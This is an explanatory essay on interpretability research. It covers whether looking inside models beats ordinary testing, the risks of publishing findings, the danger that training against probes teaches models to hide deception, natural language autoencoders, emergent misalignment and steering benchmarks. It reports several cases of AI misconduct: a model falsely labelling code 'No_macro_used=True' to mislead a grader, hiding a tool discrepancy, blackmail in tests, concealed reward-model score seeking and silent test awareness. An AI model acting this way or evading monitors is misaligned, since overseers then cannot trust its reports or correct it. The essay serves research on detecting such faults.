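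The Google DeepMind team accepts much of this. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs but agree that some people should do it. They argue only that too many researchers already prefer it, so the next person to join the field should probably do something practical. They suggest limiting exploratory work to about two weeks, after which the researcher should look for a task that would confirm the idea. They allow more time for subjects such as new architectures, where experiments take longer.

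The best example from Nanda's team partly counts against their argument, because it is better evidence for testing ideas on real problems than for choosing ideas that way. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did not set out to repair a broken safety test. According to Google DeepMind, the team was curious what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use, and noticed that the model then resorted to blackmail more often. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not very helpful before that. Nanda's team may be right to attribute his success to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

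Leo Gao of OpenAI gave a fuller defence of basic research early in the same month. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares today's practical methods to debugging a program with print statements. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer may build a false picture from them, whereas a proper debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects understanding to last longer than quick fixes, because developers who don't know why a fix works won't know when a new kind of model will break it.

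Gao argues that ambitious interpretability research does have a way to measure progress. In 2022 researchers explained a simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. Gao admits that this approach cannot itself scale to the most advanced models, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding he can devise.

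A commenter doubted that the goal was achievable even in principle, because models absorb so much of the world's detail that no person could hold it all in mind. If Gao is right, the benefits will come eventually, from knowledge whose value nobody can estimate yet. A public funder or a rich laboratory can reasonably bet on that.

### Findings that help every developer

Interpretability could also be risky if the optimists are right that understanding models makes them better and cheaper. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan worried that a better understanding of how networks work readily suggests ways to improve them. Any developer can use published findings, including one that takes no interest in safety. Models could then become more capable faster than they become safer, even though the interpretability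 researchers wanted the opposite.

Researchers who publish a finding that cuts the cost of running a model by a fifth can't control how companies spend the savings. A cautious company could spend them on more testing, and a reckless one could spend them on a larger model.

Hobbhahn and Chan thought that the decision to publish an interpretability finding depended on how much it would help safety compared with how much it would help capabilities. They recommended that researchers first show the riskier work to a small number of trusted people, and publish the rest widely.

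Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a similar warning the same year in *If Interpretability Research Goes Well, It May Get Dangerous*. He supported interpretability research, but he wanted researchers to stop sharing their work openly if they came to understand models well enough to advance the frontier. They could instead share it within a network of people who had promised not to use it that way. He acknowledged that secrecy would slow the research, and he thought open publication of work aimed directly at capabilities was a much bigger problem.

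This worry is more serious the larger the benefits are. If Casper and Hendrycks are right that the tools rarely help engineers, then publishing them rarely helps reckless engineers either. The examples that defenders use to show the field's worth therefore also support the worry. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better language model designs such as H3 and BASED. Somebody who shares Hobbhahn and Chan's concern would see this as a safety-minded field giving away a capability improvement.

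Different benefits also carry different risks. A tool that helps developers find out why a support bot misquotes refund terms does little to advance the frontier, but one that makes training cheaper could do more. Casper had simple debugging like the first example in mind when he asked for engineering value. He later held work that claims to make AI safer to a higher standard, saying it should reduce risk by more than it improves capabilities, and he thought nobody had yet convincingly met that standard.

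Some people fear that interpretability will help AI systems improve themselves until they far exceed human abilities. Goodfire's Tom McGrath writes in the company's essay on intentional design that he doesn't want this and that Goodfire isn't trying to do it. The company wants to extract knowledge from specialised scientific models, such as the protein-folding model AlphaFold, and he argues that this doesn't require general superintelligence. But Goodfire also sells tools for training language models, and customers could use a cheaper or more precise way to train for purposes that Goodfire doesn't intend.

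### Training a model to hide from the tools

Using interpretability in training creates a different danger. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe for deception fires. The model can reduce the penalty by deceiving less or by representing deception in a way the probe doesn't detect, and the penalty is the same in either case.

Suppose this probe has the same weights and bias as the complaint probe described earlier, so an activation of (1.0, 0.4) again gives a probability of 75%, this time of deception. Suppose also that only the first number is related to deception, although the probe subtracts the second from its score. If training raises the second number from 0.4 to 2.4, the probability falls to about 29%, but the model deceives as much as before. The developer gets a reassuring reading and can no longer tell whether it is accurate.

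*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known statements of the argument against using interpretability tools in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the Most Forbidden Technique". His rule is that developers should train only on a model's output, and never on what their tools reveal about how the model produced it, because they need those tools to detect misbehavior and training on what the tools reveal destroys that evidence.

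This objection matters because using interpretability for one purpose can make it less useful for another. Dario Amodei has proposed keeping interpretability as a kind of final exam for models. A developer that also uses the same tools to train the model can no longer rely on them as an independent test. Even ordinary debugging weakens the test to some extent. If a team repeatedly retrains a model until its probe stops finding faults, it selects for models whose faults the probe can't detect. One commenter on Gao's post made this point about practical interpretability in general, but noted that choosing between finished models exerts less pressure than training directly against the signal. The commenter hoped that a deeper understanding of models would be harder to fool.

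McGrath accepts that naive versions of the technique fail in this way. He says that modified versions have avoided this failure in Goodfire's experiments, including one that runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model being trained can't directly change the copy's activations, but it can still learn to write text that the probe misclassifies.

To keep an independent check, he proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. The tools used in training run constantly, so they must use little compute, and he suggests sparse autoencoders and similar methods. Testing happens once, before release, so it can use slower tools that need more compute. For this he favours AI agents that investigate a model at length, and activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations.

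Whether this works depends on how different the testing tools are from the training tools. Suppose 100 deceptive habits survive training because the training tools miss them. If the testing tools catch 90% of deceptive habits, and their failures are unrelated to those of the training tools, they will find about 90 of the survivors. If both sets of tools miss the same habits, the testing tools will find almost none, however well they did on ordinary models. McGrath concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, and that this limits how different they can be. He calls the proposal hypothetical and wants extensive tests before anybody tries it on a frontier model.

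Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, thinks the warnings from Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are entirely right for language models as developers now train them, unless interpretability becomes thorough enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But he thinks the human brain does a version of what they warn against and partly avoids the harm. People feel bad when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, even though they see and hear nothing of it. The brain's reward system must therefore be responding to a belief, which means it reads something from inside the brain's learned model of the world.

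Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In his simplified picture, beliefs improve by predicting what happens, and desires are a learned score for how good each thought or plan is. The signal read from a person's beliefs changes the reward, which changes the desires but does not directly reshape the beliefs. Wanting a friend to be well therefore doesn't by itself teach the brain to represent the friend's suffering in an undetectable form. In a language model, by contrast, the same training changes everything at once, including the representations the probe reads.

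An AI system built along these lines would avoid the technique's most obvious failure. But Byrnes soon added that if such a system happened to come up with a form of deception that the probe missed, the reward would still reinforce it. He also grants that human sympathy often fails in practice, and calls the approach a research direction that may not work.

Commenters on Byrnes's post suggested restricting the training signal to the parts of a language model that hold its desires. Nobody knows whether such parts exist, or how to create them without making the model worse. Another commenter proposed that developers let an automated process rewrite the model's prompt and leave the weights unchanged. People could then see what the system had learned by reading the prompt, without any tool that reads activations, so the proposal is also an alternative to interpretability.

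### The factual questions in dispute

The optimists, the sceptics and those who fear the consequences give different answers to these questions:

- At equal cost, do methods that look inside a model beat prompts, fine-tuning and a second model on problems that developers already have?
- Can a short explanation of a model's behaviour remain accurate in the rare cases where failures do the most harm?
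- Does undirected research on how networks work produce more useful tools in the long run than research aimed at particular tasks?
- Do published findings help developers to build more capable models faster than they help researchers to make those models safe?
- When developers train a model on a signal from its own activations, does the unwanted behaviour disappear or only become harder to detect?
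- Can tools that developers keep out of training still find what a model has learned to hide from the tools used in training?

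## Does looking inside find faults that ordinary testing misses?

Debugging a model means noticing that it does something wrong, finding out why, and changing the model so that it stops. Interpretability could help with any of these steps, but each also has an easier alternative. A developer can notice more faults by running more tests, look for a cause by varying the prompt or searching the training data, and repair the model by retraining it on better examples. The published cases are fairly good evidence that interpretability helps to find causes. There is less evidence that it reveals faults nobody suspected, and researchers who repaired a language model mostly used ordinary methods.

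### An early success with an image network

In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won ImageNet, a competition in recognising photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 16.4% of the photographs, against about 26% for the runner-up. Nobody could explain why it worked so well. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, complained that without such an explanation "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error".

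AlexNet slides small learned patterns, called filters, across the picture, and each later layer does the same to the output of the layer below. Zeiler and Fergus built a tool that runs this process backwards. It keeps one activation in a layer, sets the others to zero, and passes the result back down through the layers to the pixels, which produces a picture of whatever set off that activation.

These pictures showed two faults in AlexNet. The first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse detail but little in between. The first layer also moved its filters four pixels at a time, which sampled the image too sparsely and created false patterns, called aliasing, in the second layer. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and moved them two pixels at a time. The error on validation images fell from 18.1% in their own copy of AlexNet to 16.5% in the new network.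 They then combined six networks and reached an error of 14.8% on the test images, the best published result at the time.

In this case looking inside helped at every step, since an accuracy score alone would not have revealed either fault. But the new network also had denser connections in its middle layers than AlexNet, so the visualisations may not account for the whole improvement of 1.6 percentage points. Zeiler and Fergus also didn't compare their method with simply trying out filter sizes. One training run took about 12 days on a single graphics card, so trying three filter sizes with three step lengths would have taken more than 100 days.

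### How a natural language autoencoder works

An engineer can look at a picture of an image filter, but a language model's activations don't correspond to anything visible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic turns activations into text instead.

Both halves of the tool are modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation where a word would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone.

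Training has two stages. The first is needed because plain copies of the model wrote nonsense, having never received an activation in place of a word. The team had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many snippets of text, then trained the verbaliser to turn the activation at the end of each snippet into the summary, and the reconstructor to turn the summary back into the activation. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes its own explanations, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the reconstructor gets close to the original activation. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations to improve its reconstructions.

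The team scores the pair by how much of the variation in the activations it recovers:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A pair that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean, and the rebuilt activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.15 from the originals, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The score is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and between 0.6 and 0.8 after the second.

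The text can score well without being true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the score rose. To check for such a code, the team paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

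Invented details are a more serious problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. False claims were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several positions in the text. Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading it, but they can't check a claim about the model's computation this way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. The team therefore uses the explanations to suggest hypotheses, which it then tests by other methods.

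### Why Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian

Anthropic's best-documented use of the tool concerns early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that drew a Russian reply mentioned vodka. The word probably didn't trigger the Russian reply, because the tool's explanations referred to Russian even at positions before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

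They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the explanations mentioned the eventual language long before the model wrote anything in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The explanations also described the user as someone whose first language wasn't really English.

This led the researchers to suspect that somebody had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but mistakenly left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect small signs of the user's "real" language and answer in it. They later found training examples that matched this description.

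The tool helped researchers investigate the cause of the fault, but not notice it, since it was plain from the replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say only that the examples supported their hypothesis, and they don't report removing the examples and retraining the model. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), makes the slightly stronger claim that the data caused the fault. The paper doesn't mention a fix that reached paying customers, though some retellings describe one.

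A search of the training data would probably have found the fault without the explanations. A developer who sees Russian answers to English prompts could easily use ordinary language-detection software to find every training example whose prompt and answer are in different languages. The malformed pairs would be in the results, mixed in with legitimate translation exercises. The explanations gave the researchers a reason to run that search before investigating other possible causes. But under Google DeepMind's rule of trying the simplest method first, the search should have come before the autoencoder, and the paper doesn't compare the two on this fault.

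### A contest between the autoencoder and data search

The same paper does compare them on a planted fault. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. The training data included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. An AI agent then had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour.

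Anthropic reports that agents that couldn't see the training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they did well without the autoencoder, and adding it didn't help. When they could search all the training data, they did worse because they expected the fault to come from post-training and looked mostly there. In that case, the autoencoder raised their success rate.

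The malformed language examples were in the post-training data, where these agents would have looked first, so this result also suggests that searching that data would have worked. The autoencoder is more useful to an outside auditor who has the model but not its data, or to a developer who would otherwise search in the wrong place. Even so, the agents without training data failed more than four times out of five. The output from an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, and the team had chosen the earlier layer because previous research had found the relevant feature there, a hint nobody would have with an unknown fault.

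A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the quirk showed about equally often. How easily interpretability tools found the quirk still depended heavily on the training method. Such tests usually add the quirk after post-training, but quirks mixed into a normal round of post-training were often harder to find. The tools usually did much worse on fresh models trained to imitate a quirky one. The models had only about a billion parameters and the study did not test natural language autoencoders, but its results are a reason to doubt success rates that come from planted faults.

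### Faults that don't show in the output

In one pre-release test, Anthropic researchers asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement, which might have been deliberate deception. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. They referred to deception only at the point where the model wrote the answer. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, also showed that the earlier calculation outweighed the tool's result.

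In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts in a program. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The explanations described this as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, though the model's written output never mentioned a grader. A reviewer who read the program could have seen both the macro and the false label, but the explanations added evidence that the label was deliberate.

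The best evidence that the tool reveals something outputs don't show is about test awareness. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, recognise when they are being tested, and they can do so without mentioning it in their output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as test-aware if any of the tool's explanations described the situation as a test. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of responses in a destructive coding test, though the model never mentioned being tested, and on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark. The figure for real conversations was below 1%.

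Nobody can directly observe whether a model is aware of being tested, so the team checked whether their measure of this awareness changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to look more like real requests.

A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the model might answer dishonestly, or might realize it was a test only when asked. These worries are sensible, but the researchers didn't test whether asking works worse than the autoencoder. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the autoencoder did worse than reading the output. The model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder's explanations showed that suspicion, apparently because the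 50 positions tended to miss the relevant sentences.

### OpenAI's persona features

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave in general. Researchers discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect at OpenAI by training on bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with wrong answers in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, then trained a separate copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

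To find the cause, the researchers looked for what the training had changed inside the model:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after the bad training, and picked 1,000 features with large increases in activity.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features, and kept the ten that produced the most misbehaviour while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent.
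4. They read the texts that most strongly activated each of the ten.

The strongest feature, which the team called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed their misbehaviour. The researchers concluded that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, who also do other bad things.

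This is much stronger evidence than a description made up after the fact, because the researchers changed the feature in both directions and the behaviour changed as predicted. But they also found evidence for the same idea without looking inside the model. When they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". Someone who had read only that reasoning could have formed the same hypothesis, but would have needed another way to test it.

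Wang and colleagues also suggest that monitoring the toxic persona feature could alert developers to bad training data before a model visibly misbehaves. They trained models on different mixes of good and bad examples. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, but behavioural tests found no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

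That would be useful, but it isn't clear that the model trained on 5% bad data had a fault. It may have had one that 44 prompts were too few to expose, or it may have been harmless, in which case the feature detected only the bad data. Another of the team's experiments is more convincing. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, but the feature was more active in it, and other tests showed that the model was more deceptive. Those tests were also behavioural, though, so a wider range of ordinary testing had found the problem too.

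The researchers repaired a misaligned model without using any features. They had made it misaligned by training it on insecure code, and further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similarly short round of training on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%.

Wang and colleagues admit that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, another model could easily recognise it, and the training that caused it was short and narrow. When they ignored the test prompts and looked only at how activity changed on the training examples, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so someone reading all 100 descriptions might have become suspicious. They also say that sparse autoencoders got them further, and faster, than simpler ways of finding directions in the activations, but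 this is their impression and they didn't measure it.

Other researchers have since supported the finding. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the concern that the features merely describe a model that has already gone wrong. It identifies the relevant directions before the bad training and compares their effects with those of random directions.

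### Looking for a fault nobody has described

In most of these cases the researchers knew what was wrong before they looked inside. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays, unaware that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

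The researchers trained image models to depend on a false cue of this kind (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). They then tried three kinds of explanation. The first is the saliency map, the highlighted image that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise. The second measures how much the model relies on a concept the user names, and the third lists the training images that most influenced a decision.

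The first two methods usually revealed a tag or stripes when the user already suspected them and tested for them, but struggled with the blurred background even then. None of the three reliably detected a cue the user didn't know about. The highlighting methods also raised false alarms. In the task of judging a child's age from a hand X-ray, they highlighted the tag in models that relied on it, matching an ideal explanation with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is identical. The similarity was still 0.46 to 0.61 in models that didn't rely on the tag, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted couldn't have been confident that the model was using it.

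Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend models that identify dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model, and some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median rating on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
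|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Highlighted image | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations helped somewhat. People without a warning rated the faulty model 3 with an explanation and 4 without one, but a 3 meant they were undecided. Only people who had both a warning and the concept method tended to reject the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, published the same year, proposed a different way of measuring such explanations and argued that some may be effective for unknown cues.

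These are older methods for image models, and a natural language autoencoder avoids one of their weaknesses. The user doesn't have to name a concept in advance, because a word like "Russian" can appear in the text without anyone looking for it. But the tool still explains only the activations it is given. If a fault appears only with a rare kind of prompt that nobody has tried, the explanations may not reveal it. Casper's planted triggers pose the same difficulty, and most interpretability methods couldn't even be used to look for them.

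### Finding a fact and editing it

People debugging a system usually assume that knowing where a fault is makes it easier to fix. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using facts that a language model had memorised, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

They located each fact with causal tracing. The researcher scrambles the words "Space Needle" with random noise so that the model can no longer give the answer. She then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and sees how much of the answer returns:

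share restored = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) ÷ (normal probability − probability with noise)

For the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.47, that would recover about 51% of the lost probability, and the researcher would conclude that those layers carry much of the information.

Other researchers had used such results to decide where to edit. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer. Hase and colleagues tried it on 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. Edits did not work better where tracing had found the fact. The correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for editing, and close to zero at most other layers.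 The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain, but it also shows directly how little the location mattered. The result held for other editing methods, models and datasets. When the researchers designed an editing task that closely resembled tracing, the tracing results were related to editing success, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. One plausible reason location matters so little is that every layer adds its output to the same running vector, so an edit in one layer can override what another has contributed.

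Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap between the directions that detect a concept best and those that steer it best. For debugging, this means that a successful edit doesn't prove that the researcher has found the place where the model stored the fact. It also means that an engineer may be able to repair a model without knowing where the fault lies. The finding matters less when the cause is in the training data, as Anthropic's researchers believed in the Russian case, because a developer can correct the data without deciding which weights to change. (She could also check the data before training, which is a separate use of interpretability.)

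### What a debugging claim has to risk

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements for a claim about the cause of a fault to be falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove it wrong. The claim must name a cause that stays the same across contexts, predict what will happen when someone changes that cause, and specify beforehand which result would count as failure.

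They think many claims in the field fall short. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. In one case, researchers used chat conversations to find a feature for refusing requests, but it no longer worked on ordinary web text. Sometimes the evidence also fits two explanations. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words might detect doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would not. Examples like the training data can't distinguish the two, so a researcher has to try a sentence about a female doctor.

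They rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new failures. Sparse autoencoders and probes both get "maybe" for falsifiability and for predicting new failures, but probes pass on reproducibility and sparse autoencoders fail. Attention maps, which show the words a model draws on, fail all three. They rate only concept bottlenecks, which make a model base its decision on concepts that experts have chosen, as clearly falsifiable. In one study, a model's assessments of knee X-rays improved significantly when doctors corrected these concepts. But experts have to choose new concepts for most new tasks.

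By this standard, OpenAI's claim about personas is fairly strong, because it is about particular features and the researchers could have found that adding or subtracting them did nothing. Its main weakness is that ten features affected the same behaviour, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to the original fault.

Anthropic's explanation of the Russian replies led the researchers to predict that a peculiar kind of training example existed, and they then found such examples. To test directly whether these malformed pairs caused the replies, Anthropic could remove them, retrain from the same starting point, and count how often the model still changed language. It would also need a second run with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed instead, in case any change to the data had the same effect. If the model changed language equally often after both runs, the malformed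 pairs were probably not the cause.

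## Do steering and feature dictionaries beat simpler methods?

A developer who knows what is wrong with a model's behaviour can try to correct it by steering, which changes the activations while the model runs, or by writing a better prompt or fine-tuning the model. In direct comparisons, prompting has usually worked best. Sparse autoencoders have usually performed worse than simpler ways of reading and steering the same activations.

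### How to make a steering vector

The simplest method starts with two sets of texts, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that doesn't. The researcher runs both sets through the model, averages the activations for each at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other. Suppose that activations hold two numbers, and that polite replies average (4, 1) and rude ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 0), and shrinking it to length 1 gives the steering vector v = (1, 0). Anything the two sets have in common cancels out. The researcher then adds the vector to the activation h at each token, with a strength α:

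h' = h + αv

A sparse autoencoder already has a dictionary of directions, which it learned without anyone saying which behaviours they wanted to control. The researcher finds one whose label fits and adds its direction in the same way, or "clamps" the feature, which means holding its strength at a fixed value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp a feature in the autoencoder's version of the activation and then add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The other terms cancel, leaving

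h' = h + (α − the feature's current strength) × the feature's direction

So clamping also adds a vector, but the amount depends on how active the feature already is.

### Why strong steering damages the text

Suppose that h has length 10 and is at right angles to v. Language models rescale activations to a standard size before each operation uses them, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else:

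remaining strength of h = 10 / √(100 + α²)

Later layers receive the activation h at 0.89 of its usual strength when the steering coefficient α is 5, 0.71 when α is 10, and only 0.24 when α is 40. Because h carries what the model has computed about the question, the subject and the grammar of the sentence, the model may ignore the question or repeat itself when α is 40.

The safe range of steering strengths depends on the model and the length of the vector. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fluency held up well at strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6, on the paper's own scale, but fell markedly at 0.8 and above. The paper's steering suppressed the meaning of a text so that the model would attend to its logic, and scores on tests of factual knowledge dropped sharply.

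Even a moderately strong steering vector may be imprecise, because it shifts the activations equally at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured a prompt's effect by comparing the activations for the same reply with and without the prompt. A prompt that asked for flattery changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others.

### AxBench

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each layer, it drew 500 concepts from the labelled features of sparse autoencoders that Google had released for these models, so every concept had a matching feature, at least according to its label.

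The other methods had to learn each concept from 144 training examples, which a language model wrote for less than a cent per concept. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept, and the researchers put this instruction before the user's request.

Each method then had to work the concept into answers to ten ordinary requests. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one for each concept on half of the requests, and tested it on the other half. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

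score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer scored 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall. Any zero makes the overall score 0, so a method can't score well by mentioning the concept constantly while ignoring the request.

The researchers also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text, using AUC. AUC is the probability that the method ranks a text that contains the concept above one that doesn't, and it is 0.5 for random guessing.

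| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Win rate against the autoencoder | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning) | 0.741 | 89.0% | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | 88.8% | not tested |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.615 | 82.5% | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
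| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, by its label | 0.165 | 50.0% | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, by labelled examples | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| Probe weights | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the autoencoder. Its score also rose with model size, from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger, while the vectors gained little or nothing. Increasing the steering strength made every method worse at following the request.

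The probe was among the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that detection and steering need different directions. Even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, far above the autoencoder feature that Wu and colleagues had picked by its label.

AxBench may still be unfair to autoencoders. An automated process wrote the feature labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this process tends to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. If a label is wrong, the researchers steer with the wrong feature, though a customer choosing features from a list would have the same problem. AxBench also tests only adding a concept, which is easy to request in a prompt, whereas a developer repairing a model often wants to remove something.

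### Do dictionaries make better probes?

Researchers had also hoped that features would make good inputs for probes. A probe that uses thousands of raw activations can fit accidental patterns in a small set of examples, and using only a few meaningful features should make this less likely.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page. They focused on conditions where they expected features to help: few training examples, few positive examples, some wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

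Most of the comparisons tested whether an engineer who already has five ordinary methods would benefit from adding probes built on autoencoder features. For each task, she picks the method that does best on validation examples, and the researchers score her choice on new ones. This keeps them from trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever scored best on the final test. With plenty of good data, she chose an autoencoder probe on 14 tasks, and her average score fell slightly. Adding these probes gave no meaningful improvement when examples or positive cases were scarce. In direct comparisons, they also failed to beat logistic regression, the standard probe, when labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

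Across the datasets, the autoencoder probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for such probes when the probes combined features from the whole text instead of using only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the win rate rose to 19.6%. When they also let the ordinary probes use the whole text, the rate fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

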